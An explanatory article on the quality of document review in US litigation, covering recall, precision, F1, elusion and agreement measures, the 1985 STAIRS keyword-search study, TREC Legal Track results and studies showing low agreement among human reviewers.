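# Manual and technology-assisted review of large document collections in litigation

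## What document review is and how its quality is measured

Document review is the stage of a lawsuit or an investigation at which one side searches its own files for the documents it must give to the other. Lawyers in the United States call this duty discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. Ireland has a similar duty, also called discovery, and in England and Wales it is called disclosure.

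For a long time, people reviewed documents by reading and labelling each one, first on paper and later on screen. Collections now run to hundreds of thousands or millions of emails, messages, spreadsheets and attachments, and since about 2005 lawyers have also used software that ranks or labels documents under human supervision. This is called technology-assisted review (TAR), or "predictive coding" in older sources. Both methods miss some requested documents and select others that nobody requested, so the people who run a review and the opponents who have to rely on it need a way to measure its quality.

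### From request to production

In an ordinary US federal court case, one party serves the other with a written request for documents, such as every communication about a certain engine part over three years. The receiving party's lawyers work out which employees and systems might hold such material, and technicians copy the files, a step lawyers call collection. During processing, a vendor converts the files to a common format, removes exact duplicates and loads the rest into a review platform, a program that shows a reader one document at a time beside a panel of labels. Review follows, and then production, in which the party sends the chosen documents to the party that requested them.

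Reviewers decide whether each document is responsive, meaning that the other side's request covers it, and whether it is privileged. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, and a party may withhold a privileged document even if it is responsive. Reviewers often also label documents that contain confidential business information and "hot" documents that a senior lawyer should see immediately.

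Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe the aim of document review as finding, as nearly as practicable, "all and only" the documents that meet the criteria. They developed one of the main TAR methods and advocate it, but their definition suits manual review equally well. In exhaustive manual review, people read and label every document in the collection. Grossman and Cormack add that lawyers seldom do this to a whole collection except in the smallest matters. Lawyers usually cull the collection first by employee, date or search term and read only what remains, so they never see the responsive documents that culling removed. Even after culling, non-responsive documents often outnumber responsive ones by ten to one.

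### Who reads, how fast and for how much

Contract lawyers, often supplied by an agency, do much of the reading. GW Law's *Discovery Cost Projections*, an undated draft guide, distinguishes them from a law firm's own junior and senior lawyers. According to the guide, firms use their own lawyers particularly to review for privilege, and the two groups' rates can be very different. Someone more senior then re-reads a portion of the first-pass reviewers' work, but the great majority of documents keep the label the first reviewer gave them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives 5% to 15% as the common range for the portion re-read. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

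*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the American research organisation RAND, is the source of the best-known figures on speed and cost. It describes first-year associates and contract lawyers reviewing more than 50 documents an hour. The highest rates claimed in the material RAND found were about 100 an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader covers roughly 1,000 words a minute and takes in about half of them, so 36 seconds is enough for 600 words, or a page and a half, with no time left to think or click a button. At 50 documents an hour, one lawyer would need 2,000 hours, or about a year, to review 100,000 documents, and about ten years to review a million.

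RAND collected cost data on 57 productions by eight very large companies. In the typical case, review accounted for 73% of the cost, processing 19% and collection 8%. RAND cautioned against generalising from these companies to all litigants, or even to all large corporations, and the figures are now old. *Market Intelligence*, from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, estimates worldwide spending on the three tasks at about $19.61 billion in 2025, with about 60% going to review, and projects that review's share will fall to about 50% by 2030. These figures are modelled for the whole market, so the difference from RAND's 73% may reflect the change of method as much as any change in practice.

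ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) reports what 53 people in the industry, nearly all of them working in the United States, think document review costs. For lawyers reviewing on site, 45% put the rate above $40 an hour and 32% put it between $25 and $40. Their estimates for remote review were somewhat lower. Asked for a price per document, about a third did not know, and the most common answer from the rest was between 50 cents and a dollar. This is consistent with the hourly rates, since $40 an hour at 50 documents an hour is 80 cents a document. At that rate, a first-pass review of 100,000 documents costs $80,000, before anyone checks the work. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) gives 11 to 50 cents a document as the competitive range for review by generative AI. It cautions that all the survey's prices are practitioners'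 beliefs about market rates and have not been checked against invoices.

Bills for document review rarely become public. One did in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, because the court had ordered the plaintiff, Larry Lawson, to pay for the company's technology-assisted review of about 322,000 documents. Spirit asked for $791,700.21. eDiscovery Today's *Court Awards Defendant Over 750K in TAR Costs Shifted to the Plaintiff* (2020) reported that the court awarded $754,029.46. That comes to about $2.34 for each document in the collection, but the award covered more than the reviewers' labour. Even with software doing part of the work, lawyers spent 3,620.9 hours on review, according to Ahmadia and colleagues.

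### What the law asks for

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". The federal rules therefore do not require a party to find every responsive document. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how much the discovery matters to resolving the case, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. Two parties with identical file servers may therefore have to do quite different amounts of searching.

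Under Rule 26(g), the lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable given the needs of the case. The certificate concerns the quality of the effort. In a 2014 case quoted by Ahmadia and colleagues, *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. HSBC*, a federal court in New York wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process", only good faith and diligence.

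The rules do not specify how far short of perfection a review may fall. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the right share of responsive documents to find depends on the stakes and the cost of searching further. They call it a misconception that a review is finished at 75% or 80%, though practitioners often speak as if it were. In 2024, a court handling litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers required disclosure of the share found but declined to set a sufficient percentage. Measurements are therefore evidence about whether the search was reasonable. A party can defend a low figure and an opponent can attack a high one, so it matters a great deal what each figure leaves out.

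### The measures, on one example

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents holds 1,000 responsive ones. A review selects 900 documents, of which 600 are responsive. Every document then falls into one of four groups:

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Left out (the null set) | 400 | 98,700 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures are fractions built from these counts.

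| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | responsive ÷ whole collection | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.0% |
| Recall | responsive and selected ÷ all responsive | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| Precision | responsive and selected ÷ all selected | 600 ÷ 900 = 66.7% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 63.2% |
| Elusion | responsive but left out ÷ null set | 400 ÷ 99,100 = 0.40% |
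| Overlap (Jaccard index) | responsive and selected ÷ (responsive or selected) | 600 ÷ 1,300 = 0.46 |
| Accuracy | correctly labelled ÷ whole collection | 99,300 ÷ 100,000 = 99.3% |

Recall measures how close a review comes to finding all the relevant documents, and precision measures how close it comes to finding only those. The party that asked for the documents cares mostly about recall, because the 400 missing documents might include the one that wins its case. Precision matters more to the party that pays to have the documents read. Richness describes the collection, so the quality of the review doesn't affect it.

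A party can easily raise either recall or precision alone. If it handed over all 100,000 documents without reviewing them, its recall would be 100% and its precision 1%. The ordinary average of those two is 50.5%, which looks passable. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number, and here it is 2.0%. However, F1 treats the two kinds of error alike. If we swap the figures in our example, so that recall is 66.7% and precision is 60%, F1 is still 63.2%, but the review misses 333 relevant documents instead of 400, a difference that would matter to the requesting party.

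Accuracy, the share of documents labelled correctly, is close to useless as a measure of document review. Our review mislabelled 700 documents out of 100,000, so its accuracy was 99.3%. But a party that produced nothing would be right about all 99,000 non-responsive documents and score 99.0%. A more thorough review might select 2,000 documents and catch 900 of the 1,000 responsive ones, giving it a recall of 90%. It would also make 1,200 mistakes (1,100 documents wrongly selected and 100 missed), so its accuracy would be 98.8%, lower than that of the empty production. When richness is low, most of the accuracy score comes from non-responsive documents that anyone would have left out.

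Elusion has a milder form of the same problem. Lawyers like it because they can estimate it by reading a random sample of the documents the review left out, and because it is usually reassuringly small. In the example, the review found only 60% of the relevant documents, but its elusion is 0.40%, which is easy to misread as meaning that it found 99.6% of them. Elusion divides the 400 missed documents by the 99,100 left out, while recall divides the 600 found by the 1,000 that are relevant. Selecting nothing would give an elusion of 1.0%, so in this collection a perfect review and no review differ by only one percentage point.

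Calculating recall from elusion requires document counts. Elusion multiplied by the size of the null set gives the number of responsive documents missed (here 400), and recall is the number found (600) divided by the total found and missed. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a richer collection of a million documents, a tenth of them responsive. The review selects 100,000 documents, 55,000 of them correctly, and elusion is 5%. That is twelve times the elusion in our example, but recall is 55%, only five points below our 60%. The other side can therefore learn very little from an elusion figure without knowing the richness of the collection.

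Recall also depends on where the measuring starts. If search terms had removed another 250 responsive documents before the review began, the party would still have found 600, but out of 1,250, so its recall over the whole process would be 48%. Grossman and Cormack complain that reported figures too often cover only the selection step, as though the culling before it and the human reading after it were free of errors.

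### F1 and overlap are the same thing on two scales

Studies of software usually report F1, while studies of agreement between two people often report overlap. Either measure can be converted exactly to the other, so readers can compare results from the two kinds of study.

Write *a* for the documents that are both selected and responsive, *b* for those selected but not responsive, and *c* for those responsive but not selected. Precision is a/(a + b) and recall is a/(a + c). Putting these into the formula for F1 and simplifying gives

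F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c).

Overlap, written *J* for Jaccard, is

J = a / (a + b + c).

Divide the top and the bottom of the F1 fraction by (a + b + c). The top becomes 2J. The bottom becomes (a + b + c)/(a + b + c) plus a/(a + b + c), which is 1 + J. So

F1 = 2J / (1 + J), and in the other direction J = F1 / (2 − F1).

In the example, *J* is 600/1,300, or 0.4615, so F1 is 2*J*/(1 + *J*) = 0.923/1.4615 = 0.632, as in the table. F1 is larger than *J* except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. An overlap of 0.30 corresponds to an F1 of 0.46, and an overlap of 0.50 to an F1 of 0.67. Two lawyers with an overlap of 0.50 therefore agree as much as a program and a lawyer with an F1 of 0.67, though a reader may think the program did better.

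The simplified formula also shows that swapping *b* and *c* doesn't change the result. Swapping the roles of the review and the standard turns precision into recall and recall into precision, but leaves F1 and overlap unchanged. Both measures therefore suit comparisons between two reviewers when there is no reason to call either one correct. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, two reviewers each mark 100 documents as relevant, and 67 of these are the same. Together they mark 133 different documents, so the overlap is 67/133, about 0.50, and F1 is 0.67 whichever reviewer is the standard. Grossman and Cormack chose 67 because research on information retrieval suggests that two competent people would be unlikely to agree on many more.

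The example above assumed a correct list of the 1,000 responsive documents, but no real case has one. Somebody has to decide which documents count as responsive, usually a senior lawyer acting as subject-matter expert. This person usually labels only a random sample, which adds sampling error. A recall of 70% therefore means that the review found 70% of the documents this person would have marked as responsive. If the expert wrongly marks a document as responsive and the review leaves it out, that counts as a miss. For this reason, Grossman and Cormack call recall and precision numbers "essentially meaningless" unless one knows how they were obtained.

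For decades, people read the documents, and the other side received the ones they marked. Ahmadia and colleagues observe that parties rarely questioned this method, because there was no other and it rested on lawyers' everyday experience. Software gave lawyers something to compare it with. Grossman and Cormack argue that if a technology-assisted method is as accurate as manual review, and the profession accepts manual review as close enough, then it should accept the technology-assisted method too. Under this argument, software only has to match manual review, so it matters how accurate manual review is and whether reading everything is the best standard available.

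## 1985: lawyers overestimate what a keyword search found

Lawyers searched documents by keyword long before software could rank them, and they still use keywords to narrow a collection before review. In a keyword search, a person joins words likely to appear in the wanted documents with AND, OR and NOT to make a Boolean query, and the computer returns every document that matches. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured what share of the relevant documents such searches found for the defence in a real lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75%, but the actual share averaged 20%.

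### The lawsuit and the searches

The suit concerned the building of Bay Area Rapid Transit, the railway that serves San Francisco. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) reports that the city was suing the engineering contractors over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance, with $237 million at stake. One defendant had put its documents into STAIRS, an IBM search system. Because this was the late 1970s, typists had to enter the text, at $26 a document. The database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

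The case had just settled when the test began, but the company had other large suits pending and paid for the research. Both the company and IBM would have preferred a good result. IBM claimed that its internal studies showed recall of 80% to 90%.

The two principal defence lawyers made 51 requests for information. A paralegal turned each request into a query, ran it, and sent the lawyer paper copies of the results. The lawyer marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, then said whether to search further. The lawyer and paralegal could talk as much as they liked, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had chosen that figure as the minimum they needed to defend the case, and they also wanted every vital document.

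These were good conditions for a search. The two lawyers and two paralegals had spent a year selecting the documents from a larger set, so they had already seen every one. IBM used the four to demonstrate STAIRS to potential customers.

Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79.0% and recall 20.0%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one request passed 75%, and the next best reached 50%.

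A lawyer might not mind missing documents of marginal interest. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, therefore recalculated the averages with stricter definitions of relevance:

| Documents counted as relevant | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory and marginally relevant | 20.0% | 79.0% |
| Vital and satisfactory | 25.3% | 56.6% |
| Vital only | 48.2% | 18.2% |

The searches did better on vital documents but still found only 48.2% of them on average. That average leaves out 13 requests for which neither the search results nor the researchers' samples contained a vital document. If each of those requests had at least one vital document somewhere in the database, the average would fall to 32.6%.

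To test whether the paralegals had caused the low recall, Blair and Maron also picked five requests at random and had the lawyer repeat the searches at the terminal. The lawyer's recall averaged 15.2% and the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Estimating what the searches missed

To calculate recall, Blair and Maron needed to know how many relevant documents the searches had missed. A typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents in total, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection. At that rate, a random sample of 200 documents would contain, on average, no more than one relevant document. Blair and Maron sampled from the whole collection as a check and found no relevant documents that the searches had missed.

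The researchers looked instead where missed documents were most likely to be. Suppose a lawyer was satisfied with the results of the query A AND B AND C AND D. A document that contains A, B and C but not D doesn't match, but it may well be about the same subject. There are four sets of documents that lack exactly one term, six that lack two and four that lack three. These 14 sets don't overlap with one another or with the original results. The researchers could enlarge them by adding synonyms for the lawyer's terms.

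Blair and Maron drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer marked them in the usual way, without knowing they were samples rather than the results of another search. Blair and Maron then used the share marked relevant to estimate how many relevant documents each set held.

Suppose a search had found 30 relevant documents, and sampling suggested another 120 among the near misses. Estimated recall would be 30/150, or 20%. But this leaves out relevant documents outside the near-miss sets. If there were 50 of those, true recall would be 30/200, or 15%. Blair and Maron therefore describe their figures as maximum values. Sampling error could make the estimate for a single request too high or too low, but Blair puts the 95% margin of error on the average at 4.9 percentage points, far less than the gap between 20% and 75%.

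Blair and Maron sent the lawyers some of the same documents again during the six-month study to check whether their judgments were consistent. Blair reports that the lawyers never changed a document from relevant to irrelevant or back. This shows that each lawyer was consistent, but two lawyers might still have judged the same document differently.

### Words that nobody thought to search for

The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several names. Blair and Maron later found relevant documents that called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty". People who were criticising someone tended to write "accident", while those who might be to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". One letter referred only to "the subject of your last letter". Documents written before the accident could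 explain its cause but didn't mention it.

Technical terms were also hard to search for. A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and the people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Tracing these names took more than 40 hours of searching, and Blair and Maron stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents. Other documents listed girders and beams but never mentioned "steel quantity", and some writers spelled "gauge" as "guage".

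The searchers could have cast a wider net by using fewer terms, but some single words matched more than 10,000 documents. They added terms to get a list short enough to read, and each new term excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate the loss with a simple model. For a term to help, the searcher must think of it and the relevant document must contain it. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7 for one term, and 0.5 and 0.6 for another, the chance that a query joining both terms with AND finds the document is

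0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126.

With five terms and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the chance is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028. This exaggerates the problem, because the model treats words as independent, although words on the same subject tend to occur together. The searchers also combined the results of many queries. Still, the model explains why narrowing a search can reduce recall so much.

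Some misses may have been due to missing text rather than vocabulary. Blair's 1986 article mentions that the database usually held only selected portions of each document, a little over 100,000 of the 350,000 pages in total. A search could therefore miss a document that contained the right word on a page left out of the database.

The lawyers saw only the documents that the searches returned, and about four out of five of those were useful. Blair calls this kind of mistake the "fallacy of abundance", a phrase he borrows from Don Swanson, an early researcher on text searching. People make it when they easily find a lot on a subject and assume that little remains hidden.

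### Salton's objections

Blair and Maron also argued more broadly that full-text search gets worse as collections grow, and they thought that indexing by hand, in which a person assigns subject terms to each document, compared well with it. Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell University who had worked on automatic retrieval since the 1960s, disagreed. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) pointed out that Blair and Maron had not compared their STAIRS results with results from a hand-indexed system or a smaller collection.

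This objection stands, because the STAIRS study made no comparison with hand indexing and so gives no reason to prefer it. Blair acknowledged the lack of a comparison in 1996, though he doubted that recall with hand indexing would have been much below 20%. Salton had evidence from a test that the researcher Cyril Cleverdon ran on 44,000 documents from a NASA database, about as many as STAIRS held. Searches of titles and abstracts achieved 78% recall, against 56% for searches of terms that experts had assigned by hand. Recall figures from different tests are hard to compare, because testers who make little effort to find missed documents will report high recall.

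Salton also argued that 20% recall was normal for searches with such high precision. His main example was Medlars, a hand-indexed search service for medical literature with more than 700,000 documents. When its searches had 80% precision, recall was 19%. Users could raise recall to 89%, but then precision fell to 20% and they had to look through 500 to 600 documents. This suggests that the lawyers could have found more by searching more broadly and reading more.

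Blair and Maron (1990), in *Full-text information retrieval*, answered Salton point by point. Blair had already noted that Swanson considered the Medlars recall figures biased because of how the testers had looked for missed documents. In the original study, Blair and Maron had also argued that broad searches would give the lawyers too much to read. That is convincing for a word that matches 10,000 documents, but they also called a set of 420 unreasonably large. At 50 documents an hour, a reviewer today would finish that set in a little over eight hours, or perhaps a few days, since these documents averaged nearly ten pages each. That isn't much work in a $237 million lawsuit. I think Salton is partly right here, because the lawyers' 20% recall came from searches that kept their reading short and isn't a limit on what keywords can find.

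Salton's own remedy was to give words different weights. Under his scheme, a word counts for more if it occurs often in a document and rarely in the rest of the collection:

weight = (occurrences in the document) × (1 ÷ number of documents containing the word).

A program can then rank documents by how well their weighted words match the query. A document that lacks one search term ranks lower but stays on the list. Blair reported in 1996 that none of STAIRS's own five ranking formulas put documents in an order that matched the lawyers' judgments. However, STAIRS ranked only the documents that a query had already retrieved, so this result doesn't count against Salton's proposal. STAIRS also had a thesaurus, which took an engineer 18 months to build and cost about $150,000, but it didn't lead to any relevant documents that ordinary keywords had missed. Lewis and Sparck Jones (1996), in *Natural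 language processing for information retrieval*, concluded from the research of the time that simple statistical techniques can be effective.

These objections do not affect the finding that the lawyers overestimated how much they had found. Broader queries or better ranking might have raised recall, but the lawyers stopped searching because they thought they had found enough. The 20% figure comes from one case and four searchers. Blair expected keywords to do better where the relevant documents reliably contain a particular name, as newspaper articles about a company do.

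The figure also applies only to keyword search. It doesn't measure how much manual review misses, because nobody in the study read all 40,000 documents against each request, and human reading was the standard for judging the searches. Blair and Maron did not measure what the legal team had left out when it chose the 40,000 documents.

### Negotiated queries at TREC

The STAIRS study cost almost half a million dollars and used one company's sensitive files, so other researchers could hardly repeat it. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets research teams test their search methods by looking for the same things in the same documents. In 2006, TREC added a Legal Track, which NIST describes as a test of whether search techniques can meet lawyers' needs in e-discovery.

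For the first year, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, the organisers used a large collection of scanned documents that companies had handed over in real cases. Six research teams and one person searching manually took part, and people professionally trained in this kind of review judged the results. The lawsuits behind the search requests were imaginary. According to the TREC guidelines, each request came with a complaint giving the background and a Boolean query that the two sides had supposedly negotiated. This query was the benchmark for the teams' own methods.

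The main measure in 2007 was Estimated Recall@B, where B is the number of documents that the negotiated query matched. If the query matched 5,000 documents, the organisers compared its recall with that of each program's 5,000 highest-ranked documents, so no method could gain an advantage by selecting more. The organisers estimated recall from samples, and NIST warned that the figure for any one request could be badly wrong. The average over all 43 requests was somewhat more reliable.

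Tomlinson (2008), who worked for the software company Open Text and helped coordinate the track, tried several alternatives to the final negotiated query. He ran the defendant's opening proposal, the plaintiff's counterproposal, and a version of the final query that allowed its terms to be twice as far apart. He also ranked documents by their similarity to the query's keywords or to the wording of the request, and combined some of these methods. None had a higher average Estimated Recall@B than the final negotiated query.

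Two sides that negotiated keywords could therefore do as well as these automatic methods for the same number of documents. But Estimated Recall@B compares methods with one another, and the top-scoring query can still miss most of the responsive documents. Tomlinson's ranking programs also ran without human guidance. NIST's *Overview* describes two other 2007 tasks that included it. In one, the programs received examples of relevant and irrelevant documents after a first search, and in the other, people could revise their queries as they went. Such guidance is central to technology-assisted review, which researchers compared with manual review using results from the 2009 track.

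## 2000 to 2012: how often human reviewers agree

Lawyers can use manual review as the standard for judging software only if different people who read the same documents mark roughly the same ones. Between 2000 and 2012, researchers tested this with professional judges of search results and with lawyers working on real document requests. Two competent readers typically agreed on about half of the documents that either of them had marked as relevant. On one large government request, they agreed on only about a sixth. Researchers disagreed about whether carelessness or honest differences of opinion explained the inconsistent markings.

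### Three judges for every search

TREC relies on people to decide which documents answer each search request. According to Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin in *Relatively Relevant*, these assessors are typically retired information analysts, and one assessor usually judges all the documents for a request. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested for NIST whether TREC's results would change if someone else did the judging.

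According to NIST, each request had its original assessor and two new ones, and 14 assessors took part in total. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for each request, the new assessors reviewed up to 200 documents that the original assessor had marked relevant and up to 200 marked not relevant.

In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac report overlaps of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.43 for the three pairs of assessors. These are equivalent to F1 scores of 0.59, 0.66 and 0.60. The overlap across all the documents may have been lower, because the sample left out some documents that the first assessor had rejected but a second might have accepted.

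Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision is the "practical upper bound on retrieval performance", since people agree with one another at about that level. That corresponds to an overlap of 0.48. If a program selected exactly the documents that one assessor would mark, it would score about 65% on both measures when judged against a second assessor's labels. To score higher, it would have to predict the second assessor's choices, including the mistakes.

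Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, point out that random flaws in a standard limit what a test can measure. No method can reproduce those flaws, so even a program that found every relevant document would get less than a perfect score. They also note that scores well above 65% have since been reported for several technology-assisted methods.

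Voorhees's main finding, which reassured TREC's organisers, was that changing the assessor changed each program's score but hardly changed how the programs ranked. NIST reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings from different sets of judgments. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of programs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A tau of 0.938 means that about 97% of pairs stayed in the same order.

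Parry and colleagues repeated the test on a newer collection of short passages, with four grades of relevance and no description of what the searcher wanted. Tau was still 0.897 even though the overlap was only 0.15, but some recent programs based on language models did much worse under the new judgments.

The stability of these rankings doesn't help a lawyer much. TREC's researchers average each program's results over dozens of requests, so one assessor's habits have little effect on the ranking. A party to a lawsuit has to answer a particular set of requests and defend an absolute score, such as 75% recall. According to a textbook page from Stanford NLP, the choice of assessor can change such scores considerably.

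### Verizon's documents, read again

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) uses the labels from a complete manual review of a real request. When the telephone company Verizon was buying its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice sent it a "Second Request", a demand for more documents that antitrust authorities can make before a merger. Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees in ten states, and about 1.5 million of them were emails.

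After removing duplicates, the company had 1.6 million documents to review. For about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed them seven days a week, 16 hours a day, with one team reading for relevance and another for privilege. They produced 176,440 documents to the Justice Department. The review cost $13,598,872.61, or about $8.50 a document, more than ten times the 80 cents a first-pass reading costs at recent rates.

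About two years later, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,000 documents and gave it to two new teams, A and B. Each had five reviewers from a company that specialises in legal review, all experienced in the subject matter. Neither team knew how the original lawyers had labelled the documents. The teams disagreed on 1,487 documents, and Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the paper's three authors, chose between their labels.

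Two e-discovery companies also volunteered to run their software on the 1.8 million documents that the researchers could extract from the database. The paper calls their programs Systems C and D, with the letters assigned by coin toss so that readers couldn't tell which company's results they were seeing.

The overlaps below are calculated from the counts in the paper. The paper itself reports raw agreement, which is the share of documents that two reviews label the same way.

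| Compared with the original review | Both responsive | Original only | New review only | Neither | Raw agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 238 | 250 | 971 | 3,541 | 75.6% | 0.163 |
| Team B | 263 | 225 | 1,175 | 3,337 | 72.0% | 0.158 |
| Teams A and B, after Oot's decisions | 216 | 272 | 739 | 3,773 | 79.8% | 0.176 |
| System C | 78,617 | 92,908 | 211,403 | 1,430,684 | 83.2% | 0.205 |
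| System D | 90,416 | 81,109 | 216,359 | 1,425,728 | 83.6% | 0.233 |

Teams A and B agreed with each other on 70.3% of the documents, and their overlap was 0.281. This overlap was higher than either team's overlap with the original review, but far below the overlap among Voorhees's assessors.

### Why 76% agreement can mean so little

Team A and the original lawyers gave the same label to three out of four documents, but 3,541 of their 3,779 agreements were on documents that both called non-responsive. Overlap excludes those agreements and considers only the 1,459 documents that at least one review marked responsive. Both reviews marked 238 of these responsive.

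Raw agreement therefore has the same weakness as accuracy. A team that marked nothing as responsive would have scored 90.2%, higher than either team or either program.

Chance alone also produces a lot of agreement. The original lawyers marked 9.76% of the sample responsive and Team A marked 24.18%. If Team A had picked the same number of documents at random, its expected agreement with the original would have been

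0.0976 × 0.2418 + 0.9024 × 0.7582 = 0.708.

Agreement between Team A and the original review was 0.756, less than five percentage points above the 0.708 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For Team A and the original review, it is (0.756 − 0.708)/(1 − 0.708), or 0.16.

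The two programs agreed with the original review more than the human teams did on raw agreement, overlap and kappa. Like Grossman and Cormack, Roitblat and colleagues conclude that software that does as well as manual review should be acceptable too. They suggest that consistency may have helped the programs. Two reviewers who each mislabel a random 10% of documents will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a reviewer who makes no random errors will agree with either of them on 90%.

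These agreement figures don't show how accurate any of the reviewers were. If Oot's final decisions were correct, the original review found 216 of 955 responsive documents, giving it 23% recall and 44% precision. If the original lawyers were correct, the re-review had 44% recall and 23% precision. The counts don't favour either assumption. Roitblat and colleagues write that they don't have a solid enough foundation to say which documents were truly relevant, and they think long hours had made many of the 225 lawyers tired and inattentive.

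Software could therefore match an expensive manual review about as well as ten experienced reviewers could, but the reviewers' own agreement with it was low. One of the programs was also trained partly on the re-review that Oot had settled, so it is unfair to compare it directly with Teams A and B. Because of the coin toss, readers can't tell whether this program was C or D.

The authors also had professional interests in the subject. Herbert Roitblat listed the e-discovery software company OrcaTec as an affiliation, and Anne Kershaw had her own firm of lawyers and consultants. Verizon, which supplied the data, had just paid $13.6 million for a manual review.

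### Seven groups, one set of emails

Barnett and Godjevac compared seven groups that had far more in common than reviewers who worked two years apart, between whom a low overlap might be expected. In a trial to choose a document review provider, a company gave the same files to five providers and to a law firm, whose labels were supposed to be the answer key. When the results were inconclusive, the company used labels from a second law firm. It decided that neither firm's labels were accurate enough to be a standard, and the trial produced no clear winner.

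Each group had 6 to 17 lawyers, and all the groups received the same kind of instructions and about three hours of training on the subject of the case. They labelled each email and its attachments as one unit. After the researchers removed errors and inconsistencies, 12,130 units remained for comparison. The share marked responsive ranged from 23% in one group to 54% in another.

Raw agreement between pairs of groups ranged from 66% to 85% and averaged 75%. Overlaps calculated from the paper's counts ranged from 0.32 to 0.75 and averaged 0.49. These overlaps are much higher than those in the Verizon study, partly because these groups marked far more of the collection responsive. Two groups marking units at random at the average rate would have had an overlap of 0.23, while the corresponding chance overlap for the original Verizon lawyers and Team A is 0.07.

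Barnett and Godjevac use "overlap" to mean raw agreement. They compared their average of 75% with Voorhees's figures of 42% to 49% and couldn't explain the gap of about 30 points. The gap disappears when both studies use Voorhees's measure, because Barnett and Godjevac's average is then 49%, at the top of Voorhees's range.

Agreement falls further as more groups are compared. All seven groups marked only 1,063 (13%) of the 7,960 units that at least one group marked responsive. Groups of lawyers with the same training would therefore have handed over quite different sets of documents in answer to the same request.

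Both authors worked for Autonomy, a software company where Thomas Barnett led the e-discovery consulting division. They recommend using predictive coding for the clear documents and having people review the difficult ones.

### Does legal training explain it?

Reviewers might disagree because some understand the law better than others. Jianqiang Wang and Dagobert Soergel tested this in 2010 with four law students and four students of library and information studies. Barnett and Godjevac report kappa values for agreement of 0.38 to 0.69 among the law students, 0.30 to 0.54 among the library students, and 0.47 to 0.61 between the two groups.

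The law students did somewhat better at the top of the range, but the two groups' ranges overlap heavily. If legal training were the main cause of disagreement, we would expect lower agreement between the two groups than within the law group, and the figures don't clearly show this pattern. Eight students are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and none of them had the experience of a senior litigator.

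### The case for human error

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreement comes from plain mistakes. They begin with a game in which 11 well-known e-discovery specialists, mostly lawyers and judges, had to say which of 25 letter Ts were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. Some pairs agreed on as few as 12% of the letters. But each T's height and width differed by more than 5%, so every question had a right answer, and the players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

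The game shows that people can disagree widely about a question of fact. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that it doesn't prove responsiveness is a question of fact, so they turned to real documents from TREC's 2009 Legal Track.

For each of seven imaginary document requests, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority wrote guidelines on what counted as responsive. Law students and contract lawyers then labelled a total of 49,285 documents. The research teams in TREC could appeal against any label, and the Topic Authority made the final decision. The teams appealed against 2,976 labels and won 2,652 of the appeals, or 89%.

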